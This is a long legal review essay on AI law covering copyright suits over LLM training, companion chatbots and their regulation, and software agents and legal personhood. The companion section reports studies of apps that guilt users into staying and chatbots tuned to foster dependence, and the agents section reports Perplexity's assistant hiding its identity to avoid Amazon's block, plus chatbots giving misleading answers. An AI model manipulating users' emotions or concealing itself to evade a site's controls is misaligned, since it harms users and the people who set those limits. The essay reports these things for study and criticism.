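No appeals court has yet ruled on training an LLM. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, asked Judge Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal before the case ended (MediaPost, *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*, 2026). They argued that judges had already reached different answers (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). At the end of July no such appeal was under way, and the remaining issues were heading for trial, according to Contreras. *Bartz* settled before an appeal.

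Lawyers disagree about how far *Ross* reaches. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the argument that ROSS's AI was non-generative, that headnotes involve little creativity, and that the two products competed more directly than a chatbot and a novel do. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the decision should worry companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, calls the decision a disservice to fair use and thinks the headnotes should not have been protected by copyright. The court's refusal to treat training as a purpose in its own right is the part of the opinion most likely to trouble chatbot companies. Under that approach, someone who trains a model to sell news summaries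 would have to compare the model's purpose with a newspaper's.

The *New York Times* and many authors are making similar arguments against OpenAI in New York, where the last briefs on fair use were due on 6 November 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026)). Copyright Alliance (2026) told the judge in that case that a robust market for training licences now exists. If he agrees, Lemley and Casey's claim that licensing on this scale is impossible becomes much weaker. The claim was fair in 2020, when almost nobody sold such licences, but publishers have since signed deals with AI companies, which is evidence against it. Licensing works from individual authors one by one remains hard. The record companies' suit against the music generator Suno, the closest thing yet to Calo's assistant, will not reach the same stage before January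 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026)).

### The four tests

Scholars identified the ownership problem decades early, and Samuelson's 1986 list of candidates for ownership is still complete. Their framings of the problem partly held up. Ginsburg and Budiardjo asked who conceived the work and controlled its execution, and that question leads directly to the Copyright Office's answer on prompts. But the work-made-for-hire argument did not help Thaler, and Grimmelmann's confidence that a human contribution could be found looks too strong for text that nobody chose.

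The proposed remedies did worse. The Copyright Office declined to apply Samuelson's rule to users who supply only prompts, although companies imitate the rule by contract and a Beijing court has adopted something like it. Bridy's proposed amendment is untested. The United States has followed the advice to leave authorless works unprotected, and nothing so far suggests that people make less with AI as a result. Courts made little visible use of the scholarship, and Millett decided *Thaler* on the wording of the statute.

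Scholars identified part of the copyright problem with training. Five years before ChatGPT, Sobel described the conflict over machines that write, and Calo had described the reproduced song two years before that. But scholars hardly discussed pirate libraries, which have cost a developer more than any other copyright issue, and they underrated memorisation even after computer scientists had measured it. Some of their legal theories matched later cases. The theory of fair learning anticipated *Bartz*, and Sobel's fear for authors anticipated *Kadrey*, but the theory of nonexpressive use would have misled a lawyer in *Ross*.

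The proposed remedies for training are untested. No legislature has adopted the redistribution Sobel had in mind, and the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay was for pirated copies, not for the use of books in training. Levendowski's hope that wider access to copyrighted works would reduce bias is hard to check, because developers took the works without waiting for permission and have published little about what they used. Judges used Sag's brief in the cases about scanned books, but rulings on AI training have so far rested on precedent.

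## People who treat chatbots as companions

The dispute between Calo and Balkin over bodies hardly affects copyright, because a song infringes whether or not the machine that produced it has a body. The dispute matters more when people grow fond of a machine. Companion chatbots are apps in which an LLM keeps one personality and remembers earlier conversations, so that the user can treat it as a friend, partner or counsellor. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way.

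### Motion and speech

Calo based his idea of social valence on psychology, citing early experiments in which people attributed social roles even to shapes moving on a page. Designers often strengthen this tendency on purpose. Carnegie Mellon reportedly made its nursing robot, Pearl, more humanlike so that patients would follow its advice about exercise and pills.

Someone who gets hurt while rescuing a stranger can often sue whoever caused the danger, but someone hurt while rescuing a possession, or even a cat, cannot. Calo asked whether that rule should hold for people who form deep and predictable attachments to machines. He also asked how a court should value a lost machine when buying another would not replace the attachment. His notes cite research on voices and the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system, but his argument is about machines that move.

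Balkin used the same film to argue that a machine does not need a body to seem alive. A robot may seem alive because it moves and an AI system because it speaks, and people have long associated speech, far more than motion, with humanity. He also doubted that people are usually confused about what they are dealing with. In his account of the substitution effect, they knowingly treat the machine as a person and stop when it suits them, much as a cook uses margarine without believing that it is butter. The substitute can even be better than the original, since a robot carer never tires of its patient. Balkin expected that machines might offer "emotional succor that we find we can no longer do without".

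An accidental test came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with GPT-5. Users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days the company gave paying subscribers the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Most of the protesters had encountered it only as text or a voice on a phone. They also knew that it was software, because they complained to the company that ran it. The episode also raised Calo's question about irreplaceable machines, though here the users had never owned the service they lost.

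### The android fallacy

*How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, which Neil Richards, a law professor, and Bill Smart presented at the first We Robot conference, defined a robot as a constructed system that shows physical and mental agency but is not alive. Lawyers use metaphors to understand new machines, and Richards and Smart most wanted them to reject the metaphor that robots are "just like people". They called this the android fallacy, and they included in it the belief that humanoid robots differ in a meaningful way from others. Herbert Burkert's 2014 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend one another's work, explains that the more a robot resembles a person, the more free will people credit it with and the less responsibility stays with its designers.

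Balkin later warned similarly against what he called the homunculus fallacy, the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions lives inside the program. Both warnings hold up well on the question of who is responsible. The families suing over chatbots have sued the companies, and nobody has seriously proposed holding the chatbot characters liable.

The other half of the android fallacy is harder to apply to companions, because a chatbot's human mannerisms affect the user and a company chooses to build them in. Judge Conway let Megan Garcia sue over that choice. A lawyer who took Richards and Smart to mean that human likeness is legally irrelevant would have missed one of her better claims.

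### A vacuum cleaner that begs

Hartzog (2015), in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, treated human likeness as a sales technique. His family owned a robot vacuum cleaner named Rocco. He imagined a later version with a cute face, a voice and a stock of jokes. After serving the family for years, it begins to splutter, calls him Daddy and tells him it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Hartzog hoped he would resist, but he doubted that every child or lonely older person could.

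He wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to take the lead. Congress had given it power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, so it did not need a new statute for each technology. A company that lies about what its robot can do is acting deceptively. Rocco is a harder case because everything it says could be true. The FTC would have to call the practice unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

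The FTC had long said that emotional harm would not ordinarily count as substantial. Hartzog saw some room for the agency to act anyway, because a federal judge had recently written that she was not convinced the law excluded non-monetary harm, and the agency itself accepted that a small harm to very many people could be substantial. He admitted that emotional exploitation was the murkiest area for the agency, partly because people also use ordinary charm to sell things.

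*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, studied apps that behave much like Rocco. It examined 1,200 occasions on which users said goodbye to a companion app. In more than a third, the app responded with a tactic such as making users feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The main difference is that Hartzog's hypothetical Rocco used manipulation to get money, while the apps used it to keep users from leaving.

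### Telling people that it is a bot

Lawmakers worried about machines posing as people turned first to disclosure. California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity and deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers only public websites and apps with at least ten million American visitors a month, and it places no duty on the sites themselves.

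Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, thought that rules requiring bots to identify themselves, especially broader ones covering every bot, would conflict with the First Amendment, partly because they fit the harm poorly. A general rule would apply to an artist whose Twitter account depends on readers not knowing whether a person writes it. It would also miss much of the harm, because ten thousand fake followers make a politician look popular even if each is labeled as a bot.

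Enforcement was another problem. If an anonymous critic kept replying to a politician's supporters, the politician could report the account as a bot. The prosecutor could check only by identifying whoever ran it, so a human critic would lose his anonymity to prove that he was human. Lamo and Calo also feared that labelling machine speech would make it easy for platforms and foreign governments to block all of it. They recommended narrow rules, each justified by a particular harm.

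Most of these objections don't apply to companion apps, since a company openly runs the bot and no anonymous critic is at risk. But the article also contains the best early evidence that disclosure would do little to reduce users' attachment to bots. Its example is ELLEgirlBuddy, which Ian Kerr had described in 2004. The bot chatted with teenage girls on instant messaging services in the early 2000s to send them to a magazine's website. Few of the girls mistook it for a person, but many talked to it at length anyway, and the company studied the transcripts to learn about its customers.

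*I Smell a Bot*, a student comment on the California law published in the *Houston Law Review*, also concluded that lawmakers should move beyond transparency. That advice applies even more strongly to companion chatbots, because their users have usually downloaded an app that advertises itself as AI.

### Treating the company as a fiduciary

Balkin's remedy was aimed at the company and what it knows about its users. It would treat the company as a fiduciary, someone, such as a lawyer, whom the law holds to a higher standard because clients have to trust them. As Pozen summarised the theory in 2019 on Balkin's blog, Balkinization, people depend so heavily on firms like Facebook and Google that those firms should owe them duties modelled on those of doctors, lawyers, accountants and estate managers. In a 2016 lecture, whose abstract is also on the blog, Balkin extended these duties to the operators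 of robots and AI agents.

The three duties are confidentiality, care and loyalty. Suppose a woman tells her companion app that she has been drinking since her divorce. Confidentiality would bar the company from selling that fact to an insurer. Care would require it to protect the transcript and, on a generous reading, to check how the chatbot behaves towards drunk users. Loyalty would bar it from using the divorce to sell her a more expensive subscription.

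The model also had a constitutional purpose. American law does not treat limits on what a lawyer may reveal about a client as censorship, and Balkin hoped that courts would see rules for information fiduciaries the same way. But he wanted digital companies to have lighter duties than doctors. The companies could still make money from data and would not have to look after a user's general welfare. His version of loyalty therefore probably would not forbid an app just for being very hard to stop using.

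In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) argued that a company that makes its money from its users' data could hardly be loyal to those users, because directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They also feared that the information fiduciary model would encourage "complacency toward online platforms' structural power" by making surveillance seem acceptable once companies promised to behave well.

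Andrew Tuch, a corporate law scholar, replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. He mainly argued that Delaware law does not let directors break other laws for profit. If a statute made a company owe duties to its users, directors would have to obey it as they obey pollution rules, and shareholders could not complain about the lost income.

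The reply seems right about corporate law, but it doesn't answer the other objection, which is stronger for companion apps. A social network can in theory show advertisements without doing much harm, whereas a companion app that charges by the month makes its money from users' attachment to it. A doctor whose fee rose with a patient's affection for him would probably not be allowed to keep treating that patient.

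### How many people, and what it does to them

OpenAI's figures suggest that companionship is a small part of a very large total. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used software to classify a large sample of messages. It put 1.9 per cent under relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent under games and role-play. At about 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 per cent is nearly 50 million messages daily. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about as many weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT as showed signs of possible suicidal planning.

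Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Many used one out of curiosity or for entertainment, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

Several teams have run controlled trials, which differ mainly in length and in what they compare the chatbot with.

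| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Short sessions, and a week of daily use | Loneliness fell about as much as after talking to a person, and more than after watching online videos |
| Guingrich and Graziano (2025) | 183 people, 21 days, a companion chatbot or word games | No significant difference in social health or relationships |
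| Fang and colleagues (2025) | 981 people, four weeks, nine versions of ChatGPT use | Small differences between versions; heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues (2025) | 3,532 people, up to a month, chatbots made more or less eager for a relationship | Attachment grew, with no discernible gain in psychosocial health |

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known of these studies. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier at the end but less dependent on the chatbot than those who talked about whatever they liked. The widely reported finding that heavy users did worse is weaker evidence, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it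 more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested the cause more directly by adjusting an LLM's internal activity so that the same model sought a relationship with the user to a greater or lesser degree. Users found the moderately relationship-seeking versions most attractive. After a month, users enjoyed talking to the chatbot less but still wanted to continue, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence.

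Together, these trials suggest that chatbots give short-term comfort, but that the comfort fades sooner than the attachment. They provide little evidence about rare, severe cases. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions, and a month-long trial of volunteers is unlikely to include many people like him.

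### Whether the label changes anything

In 2018, the year California passed its bot law, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether labeling a conversation partner as a chatbot or a human changes the effect of talking about feelings. They had 98 people talk about their feelings or about plain facts to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. A person wrote the replies in both cases, so only the label differed. Talking about feelings helped people equally, whichever partner they thought they had.

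In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a difficult situation and gave each a single written response. AI responses made people feel more heard than responses by human volunteers did, but people felt less heard if they believed an AI had written the response. The label may matter less over a whole conversation than it does for a single message.

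Neither experiment tested a reminder that interrupts a relationship of many months. Trials of real chatbots suggest that knowing a chatbot is a machine may not prevent dependence. Everyone in Fang's study knew that ChatGPT was a machine, and some became dependent on it anyway. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have since argued, in *Reminders that Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky*, that a reminder could deepen an isolated user's distress by stressing that the one listener he trusts is not real. They did not test this, but nobody has shown that the reminders help, either.

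### What lawmakers chose

Legislators have made disclosure the core of nearly every rule on companions. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in early 2025. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, Senate Bill 243, in January 2026. Washington State passed House Bill 2225 in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine has applied since August 2026.

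| Law | What the company must tell users | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | That it is AI, before first use and whenever they ask | Keep health information and messages from third parties, with exceptions; not use messages to target advertisements |
| New York | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
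| California | That it is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Keep a suicide protocol and report on it; limit sexual content for minors |
| Washington | That it is not human, at the start and at intervals, more often for minors | Keep a suicide protocol; avoid "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors |
| European Union | That it is AI, unless this is obvious | Nothing specific to companions |

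California's definition shows how far thinking had moved since the state's 2018 bot law, which was about deceiving buyers and voters. The new law covers a chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whether or not anyone is deceived, and lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But it still relies mainly on requiring a notice. An early draft also barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots unless the companies could rule out certain harms, saying it might amount to a ban for minors.

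Utah and Washington borrowed more from Balkin's fiduciary idea, although neither uses his label. Utah's limits on sharing and advertising amount to duties of confidentiality and loyalty. Washington forbids techniques that include simulating loneliness or guilt when a young user tries to leave, which comes close to outlawing Rocco, at least for children.

Regulators have used the general powers that Hartzog recommended. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023 because of the risk to children, and fined its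 developer €5 million in 2025. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed banning companion chatbots for minors in October 2025. Character Technologies ended open-ended chat for under-18s the next month, without waiting for a law.

### The four tests

Scholars identified the problem of people treating chatbots as companions early and in detail, and their analysis has held up. Balkin described dependence on a machine that consoles, Hartzog described a machine that exploits affection to keep a customer, and Kerr had seen a commercial bot collect teenagers' confidences in 2004. But they underestimated the danger to life, which the suicide protocols in the new statutes now address.

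The substitution effect held up, since it describes people who know they are talking to software and still mind losing it. Social valence held up in part, because people respond as Calo said they would, even though chatbots lack the body he thought so important. The android fallacy also held up in part. It keeps responsibility on the company, but it draws lawyers' attention away from human likeness, a design feature that companion laws now regulate.

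Lawmakers adopted disclosure, the remedy with the weakest case for it. Disclosure was a reasonable answer to bots that pass for people, but the evidence so far suggests that it does not prevent attachment. Periodic reminders that the user is talking to a machine remain untested, as does the proposal to treat online companies as information fiduciaries. The Data Care Act, a 2018 Senate bill, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on these companies, but Congress never passed it. Washington State's ban on manipulative techniques will be a better test, unless courts strike it down as a restriction on speech.

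The scholarship's influence shows mainly in bills. The Data Care Act adopted Balkin's terms, and by the end of 2020 state legislators were also considering his model. The companion statutes instead imitate California's bot law, which Lamo and Calo had criticised. Legislators did regulate one kind of bot at a time, as Lamo and Calo had advised, though they may not have read that advice.

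## Software agents, contracts and legal personhood

Software that books a flight or orders groceries can leave somebody with a bill, unlike a companion chatbot that only talks. Legal scholars discussed such software in two debates that people often confuse. The agency debate is about when software acting for someone commits that person to a contract, and who pays for its mistakes. The personhood debate is about whether the software itself could hold legal rights and duties, as a company does. The two questions are largely independent. For example, a vending machine can sell drinks for its owner without having any legal rights itself.

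### Contracts that no person reads

American lawmakers answered part of the agency question before robot law existed. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without human review. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which OpenJurist reproduces, has a nearly identical definition. Under the state rule, as it appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. A program can also form a contract with a person.

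The drafters had in mind simple programs that work within preset limits. But they added in their official comment that AI might one day let software "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to include such software.

The statutes settle less than they seem to. Under E-SIGN, a machine's involvement does not invalidate a contract as long as the machine's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that Congress never explained what makes an action attributable. The state act lets people avoid being bound by some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, such as ordering eleven books instead of one on a site that doesn't let them correct the number. It has no similar provision for mistakes made by the customer's own program.

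### Borrowing the law of agency

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed that courts fill these gaps with agency law, the rules on when an employee, broker or other representative commits the person they act for, called the principal. A principal must honour deals he has authorised (actual authority) and deals he has led the other side reasonably to believe he authorised (apparent authority). When a clerk with a $1,000 limit orders $5,000 of paper, her employer has to pay if it let the supplier think she could spend that much, but not if the supplier knew about the limit.

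Chopra and White applied agency law to programs whose owners had stated their wishes badly, programs that had generalized wrongly from past purchases, and programs that malfunctioned. If the law treats a program simply as a tool, the owner tends to bear the loss in all three cases. Under agency law, the result depends on what the other side could reasonably have believed, so the loss can fall on a seller who should have noticed that something was wrong.

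Treating software as a legal agent is difficult because an agent in law is a person who agrees to act for another. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a summary that judges often follow, classes programs as instruments of the people who use them. Chopra and White relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of describing a system as if it had beliefs and aims because that is the best way to predict it. They would treat software as having intentions for legal purposes, whether or not it has any.

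Calo objected in a footnote that treating software this way sometimes serves the law's goals and sometimes hinders them, and that the book offers no theory for telling which. His example elsewhere in the article shows the problem well. The artist Darius Kazemi had built a bot that bought random items on Amazon, and Calo imagined it buying Nazi paraphernalia in France.

The contract question is the easier one. Kazemi chose to let the program buy anything, so a random purchase falls within his instructions and he owes the price, unless a court refuses to enforce the sale because it is illegal. Saying that the bot "agreed" to the sale does no harm here, but the same fiction leads to bad results in criminal law. If the bot's supposed intention counts as Kazemi's, he is guilty of buying an object he has never heard of. If it counts as the bot's own, the only guilty party is a program that nobody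 can punish. A sensible prosecutor would ask what Kazemi himself knew, probably starting with what he did after he opened the parcel.

Calo's idea of a minor offence for deploying a dangerous machine doesn't help much here, because he limited it to technology "physically capable" of the harm, which describes a delivery robot better than a shopping program.

Something close to his example had already happened. In 2014 a Swiss art group, !Mediengruppe Bitnik, gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend at random on an illegal online market, and exhibited whatever arrived. One parcel contained ecstasy. The police seized the exhibition in January 2015, but prosecutors did not charge anyone and returned everything except the drugs. They accepted that the artists had a legitimate reason for showing the pills, so the decision offers little reassurance to anyone without such a reason.

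### An airline disowns its chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers. On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time. Air Canada refused the claim, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

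Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this claim "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. He found that the airline had been careless and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

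The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot may not have been an LLM, since Air Canada never explained what kind it was using and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Air Canada would have lost under agency law too, because a principal is responsible for what its representatives say on the job. But the two theories differ when a company has been careful. Rivers based his decision on negligence, so an airline that tested an LLM thoroughly and still got a false answer from it could use the argument that worked for OpenAI against Mark Walters, that a rare error despite reasonable care is nobody's fault. Under apparent authority, the passenger would not have to prove carelessness, because the airline put the chatbot there to answer questions about fares and he reasonably believed the answer. Chopra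 and White's approach would therefore protect customers better than the reasoning in *Moffatt*, even though Rivers reached the right result.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Moffatt was dealing with the company's software, but in the newer disputes the software works for the customer and the company wants to keep it out. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) is the first federal appeals ruling on such a case. Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the assistant and let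 Amazon block it.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Judge Milan Smith read "whoever" as referring to persons and wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

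Even with the assistant treated as a tool, the court had to decide whose tool it was. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers directed the assistant, so Perplexity was entering its store. Perplexity replied that its servers never communicated with Amazon's and that the software had no intent apart from the user's. The court agreed that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. It added that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity break in, and that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the whole hacking claim fails once the user is the one with access.

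The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is almost purely about Balkin's question of how to divide responsibility among human beings, and both companies argued as he expected. Amazon quoted Perplexity's description of an assistant that "behaves like an efficient human shopper", while Perplexity's lawyers called it "mere computer software". Amazon had also launched its own shopping agents in 2025.

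The judges ruled narrowly, leaving open tort claims, cases in which Perplexity has more control over the assistant, and Amazon's power to set terms of service for its customers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

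Amazon has kept trying to shut agents out. Later that month it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, for failing to identify itself as Amazon's conditions of use require, according to The News International's *Can AI agents shop freely online?* (2026), which cites GeekWire. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some other retailers were accepting shopping agents by November. Using an agent may not be hacking, but no court has held that a shop must accept one.

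### A $400 kettle

Neither ruling covers the mistake that shoppers are most likely to worry about, where an AI assistant told to buy a kettle for under $40 buys one for $400. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's biggest banks have warned customers to be careful with purchases by AI assistants.

Under the electronic agents rule, the contract can be valid although she never saw it, but agency law determines whether the assistant's act counts as hers. The assistant had no actual authority to spend $400. But the shop saw a normal order from her account with her card, so it could reasonably believe that she had approved it. She therefore has to pay and then use the returns policy or complain to the developer. If the assistant had passed her $40 limit to the shop's own software, the shop could not hold her to the sale. A court can apply these rules without deciding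 whether the assistant intended anything. They also make Amazon's demand for identification more reasonable than it looks, because a shop that knows it is dealing with a program has more reason to check an odd order.

Judges have a harder time with software agents when a case depends on someone's state of mind. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades, and a majority held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer who had written the successful trader's software, up to the time of the trades. That test works for a program that does exactly what its author wrote, but an LLM's developers don't consider the price of each item it might buy or sell.

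More recent scholarship has mostly kept agency law but stopped attributing intentions to software. Ian Ayres and Balkin argued in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards of conduct instead of looking for a mental state in the software. This is a fair answer to Calo's complaint, since it tells courts to ignore supposed intentions in every case. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl similarly concluded in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that people remain responsible for what AI agents do, and that the agents should not become legal persons however human they seem.

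Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is more sceptical about borrowing the rest of agency law. He thinks agency law identifies the right problems, such as an agent who knows more than the principal, has too much discretion or serves someone else's interests. But its usual remedies are pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. Money does not motivate an LLM, which also works too fast for a person to watch every step and has nothing to lose in court. Agency law therefore seems useful for deciding who bears the loss from a bad purchase, but not for preventing one.

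The United Nations commission on trade law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) includes an optional rule much like the one Chopra and White wanted. A party cannot rely on what the other side's system did if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Countries can choose whether to adopt the model law, so it is not yet evidence that the rule works.

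### Could the machine be the person?

Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) is the starting point of the modern personhood debate. Solum imagined a program that takes over more and more of a human trustee's work, until someone proposes naming the program trustee. One objection is that the program may lack judgment in unforeseen situations. Another is that nobody could make it pay for its mistakes, though Solum thought insurance might cover them. He also imagined an AI that claims constitutional rights for its own sake, and he was unwilling to dismiss the claim just because the AI was not human. Calo, who called Solum's approach "older, wiser" than Chopra and White's, described him as doubtful that artificial systems have intentions but open to making them legal persons for some purposes.

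Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2015 that software might gain the powers of a legal person without anyone's permission. Someone could form a limited liability company, sign an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, and then resign as its only member. The software would then control a company that could still own property and make contracts. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other. Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that criminals would find such companies especially attractive. No court has tested Bayern's scheme.

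In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for paying for the damage they cause. The reasoning, which Cofone (2018) quotes from an earlier draft in *Servers and Waiters*, was that the more autonomous robots become, the less they are simple tools, so ordinary liability rules no longer suffice. Cofone wrote that Parliament had declared robots to be electronic persons, but it had only asked the Commission to study the idea.

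In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, because legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant in pieces, but they thought it would be a mistake. A company that caused harm through a robot could blame the robot, which would have no money unless somebody gave it some, so a victim who won in court might have nothing to collect. Courts can sometimes hold the people behind a company liable when it exists only to dodge debts, but they would have no settled way to do the same for a robot.

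This argument has held up very well. Air Canada, at least as Rivers understood its defence, tried the same thing without legislation by shifting its responsibility to a chatbot that could not pay. Europe has also dropped the idea of electronic persons. The Commission's expert group on liability saw no need for them in 2019, and Parliament itself said in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

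### Between a tool and a person

Cofone proposed a continuum instead of two categories. Each system would be governed by the law of whatever it most resembles, whether that is a tool, an animal, a child, a company or an adult. Its place on the continuum depends on Calo's qualities, except that Cofone, like Balkin, thought a body should make no difference. He also divided emergence into agency and unpredictability. Calo had suggested a third category, "quasi res" (roughly, "a sort of thing"), for machines that people respond to socially.

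Courts have so far used the two categories that Cofone criticised. The Ninth Circuit had to, because it was interpreting a statute that applies to persons, and Rivers treated the chatbot as a web page. A continuum would not have helped either of them much, because a judge who placed a shopping assistant close to a child would still have to decide whether the user or the developer should be treated as its parent.

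Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 preemptively ruled out legal personhood for AI. Their laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, and were prompted at least as much by campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and lakes as by fears about AI. A 2025 Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from marrying or owning property. None of the three laws clearly blocks Bayern's route, because the legal person there is an ordinary company, not the software that runs it.

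### Cruelty to machines

A machine can have some legal protection without being a person, as animals do. Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, proposed this for social robots in a paper at the first We Robot conference. She based the proposal on the observation that people feel for machines that seem alive. At a workshop in 2013, she and a colleague gave groups small robot dinosaurs to play with, then asked them to destroy the robots. The participants refused, and one took a hatchet to a dinosaur only after hearing that all the dinosaurs would otherwise be destroyed.

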